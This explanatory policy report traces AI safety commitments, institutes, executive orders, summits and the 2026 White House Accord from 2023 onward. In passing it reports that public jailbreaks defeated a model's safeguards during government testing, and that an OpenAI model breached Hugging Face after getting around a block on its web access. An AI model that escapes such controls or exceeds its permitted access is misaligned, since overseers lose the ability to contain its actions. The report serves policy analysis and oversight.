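# What survived of AI safety institutions and practices after the 2025 political retreat

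## What had governments and AI companies agreed on by the end of 2024?

In 2023 and 2024 governments and AI companies built a first set of institutions to manage severe risks from the most advanced AI systems. The US government obtained safety promises from leading developers and issued an executive order on AI. The United Kingdom hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and both countries founded institutes to test AI models. At a second summit, in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish the conditions under which they would hold back a model. Most of the people involved agreed that governments and developers should test the most capable models for severe dangers, a view this report calls the 2023 consensus. In January 2025 US federal policy began to move away from that agenda, and the summits did too. How much this 2025 retreat undid depends a good deal on how firmly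 the institutions and promises were established beforehand.

### Frontier models and the tests for them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) defines it by models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This definition shifts as models improve, which makes it awkward to use in a rule, because a company needs to know beforehand whether the rule covers it. Lawmakers therefore tend to use the amount of computing that goes into training a model as a proxy, since the developer can work that out before training starts.

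Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or very large damage. Officials in this period repeatedly warned that a model could help an amateur make a biological or chemical weapon, speed up major cyberattacks, or escape human control. Not everyone found these equally believable. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, conceded in her foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that risks which had not yet caused harm were "more contentious and polarising".

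An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. Testers may ask the model exam questions, or give it software tools and a task inside a simulated computer. They may also red-team it, which means attacking it to try to trick it into misbehaving. Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model in these ways before its public release, while the developer can still change it.

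For example, the US and UK institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on October 22, 2024. To measure hacking ability, the US institute gave it 40 publicly available cybersecurity challenges. It solved 32.5% of them, one challenge fewer than the best of the older models used for comparison, which solved 35%, according to *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US institute's parent agency. The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and at "apprentice" level the new model solved 36% against 29%. The testers warned that small gaps like these could be noise.

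On multiple-choice questions about biology research tasks, the model mostly did far worse than human experts, but when the testers gave it bioinformatics software, it sometimes beat the experts. So the same model could look harmless or rather capable depending on how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities. In most cases, publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, got past the model's safeguards.

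The institutes gave Anthropic these findings before the release and called them preliminary. They had set no pass mark and had no power to stop the release.

### Promises to the White House, July 2023

President Joe Biden announced the earliest of the agreements on July 21, 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight items. The companies agreed to have staff and outsiders red-team new models for dangers such as weapons development, hacking and self-copying. They also agreed to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that would let a thief run a trained model. They would reward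 outsiders for reporting flaws and publish a report on each major new model, including its safety evaluations. The remaining items covered labels for AI-generated sound and images, research on bias and privacy, and the use of AI against problems like cancer and climate change.

Where these promises concerned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so they covered no existing product. The promises also had no enforcement mechanism. An Associated Press report carried by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted the same day that the text did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The administration described the commitments as a first step toward binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulation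 on the same subjects came into force.

### Executive Order 14110, October 2023

Biden's order of October 30, 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), went further because part of it imposed requirements on companies. Biden based those requirements on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense.

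The duty fell on anyone developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". In plain terms this was a large general-purpose model that could seriously help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or that could evade human control by deception. A model counted even if its developer had put safeguards on top, a sensible choice given how easily safeguards gave way in the tests of Claude. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about three things:

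- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from attackers
- who held the model's weights, and how they secured them
- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what they had done about the results

Until the government set a better definition, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second also had to report those clusters. At full capacity, a cluster of that size could perform 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days.

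The order required a company to report if it found that its model could help someone make a pathogen, but gave officials no power to block the release of any model.

Companies did comply, handing over red-team results, training plans and details of their computing clusters, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (October 2024). But the regulation meant to make this reporting routine was still a draft. The Bureau of Industry and Security, a branch of the Commerce Department, had put out *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) for comment that September. It would have required developers to report every quarter on their plans for the following six months, according to the law firm Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements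 for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

### Bletchley and the two institutes, November 2023

Two days after Biden signed the order, delegates from 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park. China and the United States both joined the resulting declaration. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns, and resolved to study the risks together. Each country would set its own policies, which might differ "based on national circumstances". The declaration imposed no binding duties and created no body to monitor compliance. The UK government, which hosted the summit, nonetheless referred to a "shared consensus" in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

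On the second day, a smaller group reached a more concrete agreement that models should be tested both before and after release. The group included ten countries, the EU, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and several other developers. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders did some of the testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's record of that session, does not list China among the participants.

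Britain launched its AI Safety Institute the same day, building on a team that ministers had assembled over the previous four months. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promised funding for the rest of the decade, and the institute got priority use of a new national supercomputer, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023). Under its founding paper, the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe, and took no responsibility for release decisions.

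The institute also depended on companies for access to their models, which they were slow to provide. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four developers that had agreed to early access at Bletchley had not yet provided it, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) discussed the report the next month. The institute's staff later recalled that there had been "no playbook" for such a body, but by the time they published UK AISI (2024), a review of their first year, they were regularly running evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

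The US institute dates from the same week. Biden directed the Commerce Department to create it inside NIST, a non-regulatory measurement agency founded in 1901, according to the department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). In August 2024 the institute signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, which would give it access to their major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In October a national security memorandum made the institute the center of the federal government's testing of advanced AI.

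### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

By the Seoul summit, a few developers had begun to write their own rules for dangerous models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, dates the earliest of these safety frameworks to September 2023. On May 21, 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies would each publish one. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists most of the big American developers, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

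The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each company that signed it to assess a model's risks, including before release. The company must then set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless reduced, and give specific examples. It must also explain which safeguards will keep the risk under the threshold and what it will do if they fail. In the extreme case, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company had to publish its framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025.

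A promise not to build something is a strong one for a business, but the companies set the thresholds themselves, could change their approach as long as they explained the change publicly, and could withhold commercially sensitive details. Thresholds set by outsiders might have fixed this. At the close of the summit, 27 countries and the EU, this time without China, agreed to work on shared risk thresholds before the French summit, the law firm Freshfields reported. Governments also backed further editions of an international scientific report on AI risk, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led that report, welcomed the company promises and added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

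### How easily it could come undone

Very little of this rested on legislation.

| Instrument | What it rested on | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Company promises | A company's change of mind |
| Reporting duty in Order 14110 | A presidential order under an older law | A new president's signature |
| Bletchley Declaration | A political statement | Loss of interest among governments |
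| UK institute | Government policy and budget | A decision by ministers |
| US institute | A presidential direction and an agency budget | A decision by the administration |
| Seoul commitments | Company promises | A company's change of mind, publicly explained |

The European Union's AI Act was the large exception. It became law in 2024, but its duties for general-purpose models did not start until August 2025. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a state bill on frontier models in September 2024.

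On October 21, 2024, more than 60 companies, universities and advocacy groups wrote to the leaders of Congress, asking them to put the US institute into law before the end of the year. The signatories, led by the technology trade association ITI and the advocacy group ARI (2024), included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Committees in both chambers had already approved bills to do this, but Congress passed neither. Nearly all the institute's staff were recent enough hires to count as probationary, which made them much easier to dismiss than other civil servants, as the policy analyst Dean Ball pointed out in early 2025 in *On the US AI Safety Institute*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Donald Trump rescinded the executive order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office and less than fifteen months after it was issued, according to the Congressional Research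 Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

He had promised to. Opposition in Washington came largely from Republicans, and Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) described it a month before the handover. Senator Ted Cruz, about to chair the committee that oversees commerce and science, was a vocal critic of the order. JD Vance, the vice president-elect, had argued that too much regulation would help only established companies and hurt startups. According to Ball, many Republicans saw AI safety as a progressive cultural cause or as a cover for censorship by big technology firms. Ball thought the Biden administration had invited this by stretching "AI safety" to cover everything from bias and misinformation to human extinction. The White House list of 2023, which included both weapons tests and bias research, somewhat supports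 this view. Yet Ball wanted to keep the institute and give it more money, and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, praised its parent agency's technical help to the rest of government. Opponents seem to have objected more to the order and the language of AI safety than to the testing.

The companies also agreed on less than their signatures suggest. The Seoul commitments are about severe risks, but when Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, endorsed them, he welcomed the industry's turn to "the most pressing concerns" and gave misinformation, data security and bias as examples.

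One interpretation of later events is that the 2023 consensus was shared by a few governments at a favorable moment and collapsed when the US administration changed. Another is that the summits and slogans faded, but testing, published frameworks and reporting became routine with little public attention.

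## What did US federal policy drop in 2025, and what replaced it?

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, along with dozens of other Biden-era orders, in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. This ended the reporting requirement for developers of the largest models and owners of very large computing clusters. The draft rule that would have required quarterly reports never took effect.

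Legally, this was the largest loss of the retreat, because the reporting duty was the only part of the American program that was mandatory for companies. The revocation left in force the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to impose the duty, so Trump could have issued his own reporting order but chose not to.

### New instructions for the agencies

Revoking an order does not automatically undo the guidance, contracts and offices that agencies have created under it. Trump addressed those on January 23 in Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review what agencies had done under the old order, then suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of extending American dominance in AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes this as an instruction to end all the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced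 models, but the order's wording was a little looser. It left officials some discretion, and the US testing institute stayed open, with a new name from June.

The first of the eight principles in Biden's order was that AI must be safe and secure, which he tied to "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations", according to govinfo, the government's publishing site. Trump's January order changed the policy's purpose, putting competitiveness and national security first.

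The changes at NIST were smaller and came gradually. Wired reported in March 2025 that the agency had sent new terms to outside researchers working with its AI institute. The terms no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness, and asked the researchers to help reduce "ideological bias" in models. NIST lost staff in that winter's dismissals of probationary federal workers, and in May the White House asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by $325 million. In July the administration told NIST to rewrite its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI, and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

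Because NIST is not a regulator, these steps did not change any company's legal duties, but they did affect what NIST's experts worked on. The officials who edited the instructions mostly removed bias and misinformation, the subjects Dean Ball thought had turned Republicans against AI safety. They did not ask NIST to stop testing models for weapons or hacking risks.

### What the AI Action Plan kept

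The administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. Trump signed three executive orders alongside it, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. He used them to speed up data center construction, start a program to export American AI, and require federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of accuracy and ideological neutrality.

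According to the Arms Control Association, the White House saw AI as a race, primarily with China, and believed the best way to win was to leave companies alone. Fortune (2025) traced the approach to Sriram Krishnan, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, the president's AI and crypto adviser. They shared the view of Silicon Valley's "accelerationists" that excessive caution does more harm than good. By this argument, even a reporting rule that companies can easily comply with is harmful, because each rule makes the next one easier to add and rivals abroad face none.

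Even so, the plan kept much of the 2023 agenda. It acknowledged that the most powerful systems might soon help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It called for the US testing institute to evaluate frontier models for those dangers, together with the developers and the national security agencies. Because American models were ahead, the plan argued, dangers found in them would show what adversaries would have a little later, a reason that fits the race with China. The plan also included research on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, and on keeping AI systems under control.

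On biosecurity, the plan would go further than Biden's policy in one respect. It would require institutions with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. It also calls for enforcement, where the government had so far relied on suppliers' own statements.

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classifies the plan as applying primarily to the government and not to the private sector. The plan was a list of recommended actions for agencies, which officials expected to carry out over six to twelve months. Agencies could ignore the recommendations, and developers had nothing to comply with. The plan dropped mandatory requirements but kept the concern about weapons and hacking, which is decent evidence against the idea that the administration thought catastrophic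 risk was imaginary.

### Pre-release review comes back, for hacking

In 2026 the administration began to move away from its hands-off approach. It restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 was delayed. Officials used compulsion in at least one case. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Biden's order, whose reporting rules the administration had called a burden, had given the government no such power.

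The general policy that emerged was gentler. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, seventeen months after the revocation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents it as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure while keeping the country's lead. Much of the order concerns the government's own defenses. It gave agencies 30 days to better protect federal networks and to set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where companies and officials would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It also told prosecutors to prioritize crimes committed with AI.

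The part on frontier models works as follows, according to the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency build a classified benchmark that measures how capable a model is at cyber operations. They also set the score at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They consult NIST and several White House officials.
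2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. The director of the NSA, the agency that handles electronic intelligence, makes that decision after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The government and the developer then choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

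The 30 days come before the trusted partners receive the model, so the government sees it well before the public does. Trump gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to work this out. He also specified that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or advance approval for releasing a model.

Trump's order again had federal officials looking at unreleased models, and PPC Land, a marketing trade site, called it a full circle. But participation is voluntary, whereas Biden's order required companies to report. Biden's reporting duty covered weapons of mass destruction and the evasion of human control as well as cyberattacks, while the 2026 benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. Developers could tell whether Biden's duty applied to them from a published threshold of 10^26 operations, but the threshold under Trump is secret.

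Trump's 2026 order goes further than Biden's in one way: government staff can work with a model directly for up to a month. Under Biden's order, companies sent in the results of their own red-team tests, and the institutes tested models only because Anthropic and OpenAI had separately agreed to it. For hacking risks, direct access is probably more useful than a report, since a developer's testers may miss things that NSA specialists would catch.

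The Congressional Research Service said the scheme could fall short if big developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or a month proved too short. It also pointed out that files containing sensitive model details would attract attackers. The order provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funds for its clearinghouse. The Service described the order as part of a longer shift from AI safety, such as making models act in line with human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from attack.

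They also raised an awkward question for Congress about how the forced suspension of Anthropic's model might affect companies' willingness to cooperate. A developer that has watched officials shut off a competitor's product has a strong reason to volunteer for review, though its participation would then be only loosely voluntary. It also has a reason to keep its most alarming results to itself.

Industry publicly welcomed the order, including Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Anthropic, which called it an important step in strengthening American leadership.

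The most detailed criticism of the design comes from Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Liu objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides who meets it, and that no qualified outsider can catch mistakes. There are also no criteria for becoming a trusted partner, although that status brings early access to the most advanced models. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, which do not depend on developers' money, check the assessments and that NIST publish the criteria. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that these changes would slow the process somewhat but considers the delay manageable.

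### The framework that stayed private

The administration met its deadline. A White House official said in early August that the voluntary framework was complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). On August 4, officials presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, and those present agreed to it. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News.

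Outsiders know about the framework from people who spoke to reporters. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account. The framework reportedly applies to models that are closed (the developer keeps the weights to itself), are state of the art, and present a national security risk. According to Nolan's source, officials had not clearly defined either of the last two conditions. Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and a mixed group of officials reviews it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the company's own employees may face limits on using it.

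The limit on employees, if accurate, matters because companies often use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. Earlier governance proposals had mostly ignored that period, and neither the 2023 commitments nor Biden's order restricted internal use. A review that did would address a neglected risk, though only for the weeks in which the government holds the model.

Leaving out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is harder to defend on security grounds. Nolan points out that the models Washington fears most include open-weight releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, though these companies probably wouldn't join a voluntary American scheme anyway. American developers of open models disagree about whether the omission helps them. It spares them the review, but it may lead customers to prefer products that seem to have government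 approval.

Several critics objected to the secrecy. The advocacy group ARI wrote on X that a rulebook known only to the companies does not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared the system would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach and called it a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted to put a civilian agency in charge whose decisions people could see and question.

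Thierer and ARI agree on this point even though they want nearly opposite policies. There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark itself secret, since a published list of hacking tests would help attackers and let developers train their models to the test. The case is weaker for the rest of the framework, because publishing the length of the review, the definition of a covered model or the way officials choose partners would give little advantage to anyone.

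In its own proposal that month, ARI (2026) recommended replacing the scheme with binding standards. Government would write them, drawing on industry practice and independent experts, and government examiners would check that developers met them. Accredited private verifiers could help later, once their market was strong enough to resist capture by the companies they check, but officials would still make the final decisions.

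### The White House Accord

By September, leaders at several of the companies had suggested that the industry slow frontier development or risk losing control of it. A series of security incidents, including an OpenAI model's breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, had added to the pressure to slow down. On September 29, Trump invited the executives to the White House and signed a short document with them. Some reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and others call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

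According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), six company leaders signed the accord alongside the president: Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, xAI's Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Each company agreed to set up four layers of checks.

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
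- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same thing.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company deals with what they find.

The arrangement resembles the one at public companies, which have financial controls, an internal audit department, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. But financial auditors follow published accounting and auditing standards, and in the United States a regulator inspects the firms that audit public companies. The Accord does not yet have such standards or a regulator to inspect its auditors. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices, but for now each company and its auditor decide what "operating as intended" means.

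Set beside the eight commitments of July 2023, the Accord is narrower in subject and more specific about company organization.

| Commitments of July 2023 | Accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming by staff and outsiders for major new models, on biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks, self-copying and societal harms such as bias | Continuous monitoring in training and use, on cyber, biological and chemical threats, alignment and unintended hacking; outside auditors check the controls |
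| Sharing information on dangers with other companies and governments | Regular meetings among the companies on standards |
| Protecting unreleased model weights | No counterpart |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | No counterpart |
| Labels or watermarks for AI-made sound and images | No counterpart |
| Public reports on each major model, with safety evaluations | Reports to a committee of the board |
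| Research on bias and privacy, and a general promise to empower safety teams | A dedicated internal team to check the controls |
| Using AI against problems such as cancer and climate change | No counterpart |
| In force until regulation on the same subjects arrives | Voluntary, though the signatories say a law may make sense "over time" |
| No penalties | No penalties |

The Accord is stronger than the 2023 promises in some ways. Those promises centered on the public release of new models, while the Accord also covers training, when a model may already be able to do damage inside the company. Naming a board committee also gives someone at the top a defined job, which makes it harder for a chief executive to say later that nobody had passed on a warning. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, The New York Times reported on the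 day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face breach. A team with direct access to the board is a sensible remedy for that problem.

The most important loss is public reporting. In 2023 the companies promised to publish their safety evaluations and the results of adversarial tests. Under the Accord, they report this information upward inside the company, with no duty to publish it. The signatories claim that the Accord's four layers will give the public confidence, but the public would have to take the findings on trust. The Accord also omits protection of model weights, which is odd given how much the administration worries about theft by foreign rivals. Companies may well keep publishing results and protecting weights anyway, and some have other obligations to do so.

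The list of signatories also shrank. Seven companies signed the earlier promises in July 2023, 15 had signed by the end of that year, and Apple joined in 2024 (White House, 2024). Six companies signed in 2026. Microsoft and Amazon, both among the original seven, did not. xAI was the only newcomer, since Nvidia had joined the earlier promises in their second round.

Signing required little change from companies that already did most of this. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, observes that the six had already adopted several of the practices. The article also notes that such controls do not always work, since the OpenAI model in the Hugging Face breach had got around a mechanism meant to block its web access. Those who think safety practices became routine can cite the accord, because the president was endorsing habits that companies had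 formed without him. But the signatures are very little evidence of whether a company would keep those habits in a quarter when doing so meant losing its lead.

According to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He announced no way of enforcing it. Duball reports his reasons: the companies had done "tremendous self-policing", and outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models. He trusted the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who misused them. His argument about complexity is in tension with the Accord's third layer, which depends on outsiders getting into the models, and with the NSA's benchmark. Duball notes that Trump did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies for deceiving consumers and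 so may be the agency most likely to pursue a broken public promise.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger, because the public suffers the consequences of the companies' mistakes. Zuckerberg described the Accord as a start. The signatories left room for later laws, although Trump still opposed federal legislation.

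The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in official documents and correspondence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the change, and *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) calls "super intelligence" the government's preferred term. The order changes only vocabulary, but it makes documents harder to read. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability, as do many of the people who warn about it. In a federal document written after September 2026, the term may refer to an ordinary chatbot.

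Within days Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Biden had given the leading role on frontier models to the Commerce Department and its measurement agency. By October 2026 the head of the NSA decided which models needed special attention, and Clayton led the president's group on AI.

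## How did safety lose its place at the international AI summits?

Safety dropped off the official agenda in Paris, where France hosted the third summit on February 10 and 11, 2025. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order three weeks earlier, but France set the agenda and had renamed the event the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity and attract money to the French AI industry. He announced more than €109 billion of investment, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli's commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS.

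The summit series had no secretariat or standing agenda, so each host government could decide what it was about. A month before the Paris summit, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, listed securing the future of the series as the top aim for the meeting.

### Four summits and their texts

| Summit | Severe risks in the final texts | Who signed | What it created or started |
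|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | A warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | An international scientific report on AI risk |
| Seoul, May 2024 | A plan to agree on risk thresholds; company promises to hold back dangerous models | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers from 27 countries and the EU, without China | Company safety frameworks; plans for a network of testing institutes |
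| Paris, February 2025 | A mention of the earlier company promises | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the US and UK | A platform for public-interest AI; observatories on energy and jobs |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A mention of "potential security aspects" | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, UK and China | Several voluntary platforms for sharing tools and know-how |

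Britain had capped its summit at 100 people from about 30 countries. France invited more than 1,000 from over 100. The French summit's statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, deals mostly with access to AI, jobs, energy use and international cooperation. The signatories commended Bletchley and Seoul and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". The only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", roughly the risk of misinformation. They did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and they did not set the shared risk thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

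India hosted the fourth summit a year later, the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The summit's declaration (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*) has seven themes, which the organizers called chakras. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in it, while "voluntary" appears ten times. Under "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories recognized the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and welcomed a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of benchmarks, tools and good practices. The Commons could help countries without their own testing institutes, though no one is required to use it or contribute to it.

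Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, 22 signed in Paris and 26 in New Delhi. Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel also all endorsed the New Delhi text, so it probably requires very little of any of them.

### Why Washington stayed out

The US government declined to give its reasons for not signing the Paris statement, the Law Gazette reported. According to Caroli, American officials reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who attended, cites The Times in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI. The US had reportedly stipulated that the statement should not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The statement omits existential risk but refers to the other two.

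That concession may have mattered little to the hosts. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for Macron, had dismissed existential risk as science fiction, according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*.

Vice President JD Vance explained the administration's general view in a speech. He said he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", and that AI safety had been the title of a conference "a couple of years ago". He made four points, which Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) gives verbatim. He said that American AI would remain the world's standard and the US the partner of choice, that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, that American AI would stay free of ideological bias, and that the administration would make sure AI created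 jobs for American workers.

Vance's best-remembered line was that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He went on to say that it would be won by building, in a passage about power plants and chip factories. He also attacked the EU's rules on online content and data protection, and warned other governments against partnerships with authoritarian regimes. Near the end he conceded that his approach did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", but added that "focus matters".

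His main argument against safety rules, which he had also made before taking office, was that they favor established companies. He said that when a dominant company asks for such rules, governments should ask whether the public or the company would benefit. This is a fair worry about licensing, since a large company can afford the lawyers and a startup often can't. It is a weaker objection to what the earlier summits had produced, because the Seoul promises bound only the companies that made them, and most of those were incumbents taking on costs that their smaller rivals did not have.

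Macron told the same audience that AI needed rules to move forward. But Caroli thought Vance agreed with the French on playing down risk and promoting investment. The two governments differed more over European regulation than over whether the summit should discuss catastrophic risk.

### Why London stayed out

Britain gave reasons for not signing the declaration. In a July 2025 letter to a member of the House of Lords, government minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the government had agreed with much of the declaration, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security". Britain did sign separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied following Trump, saying "this isn't about the US", according to BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

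Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, could not tell what in the text the British government disagreed with when it refused to sign. The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal because it kept open the chance of working closely with American partners. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet suggested more charitably, in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, that Britain might be defending the legacy of the Bletchley summit.

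The New Delhi declaration makes Britain's official explanation for not signing the Paris statement harder to believe. The declaration has less on global governance than the Paris statement and only one vague paragraph on security, yet Britain endorsed it. Either the government lowered its standard within a year, or something else influenced its decision in Paris. The obvious candidate is the US, which also signed this time. The New Delhi text does much more to meet the reported American objections, since it does not mention diversity or the United Nations and treats energy mainly as a matter of efficiency.

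### The promises that came due

Safety frameworks from the companies that signed the Seoul commitments were due by the Paris summit. MLex (2025) reported that four more developers signed days before the summit: Nvidia and Magic from the US, and MiniMax and 01.ai from China. Paris was the obvious place to compare the frameworks, but the organizers provided no occasion to do so. Campos and Touzet write that the program excluded any follow-up from the companies.

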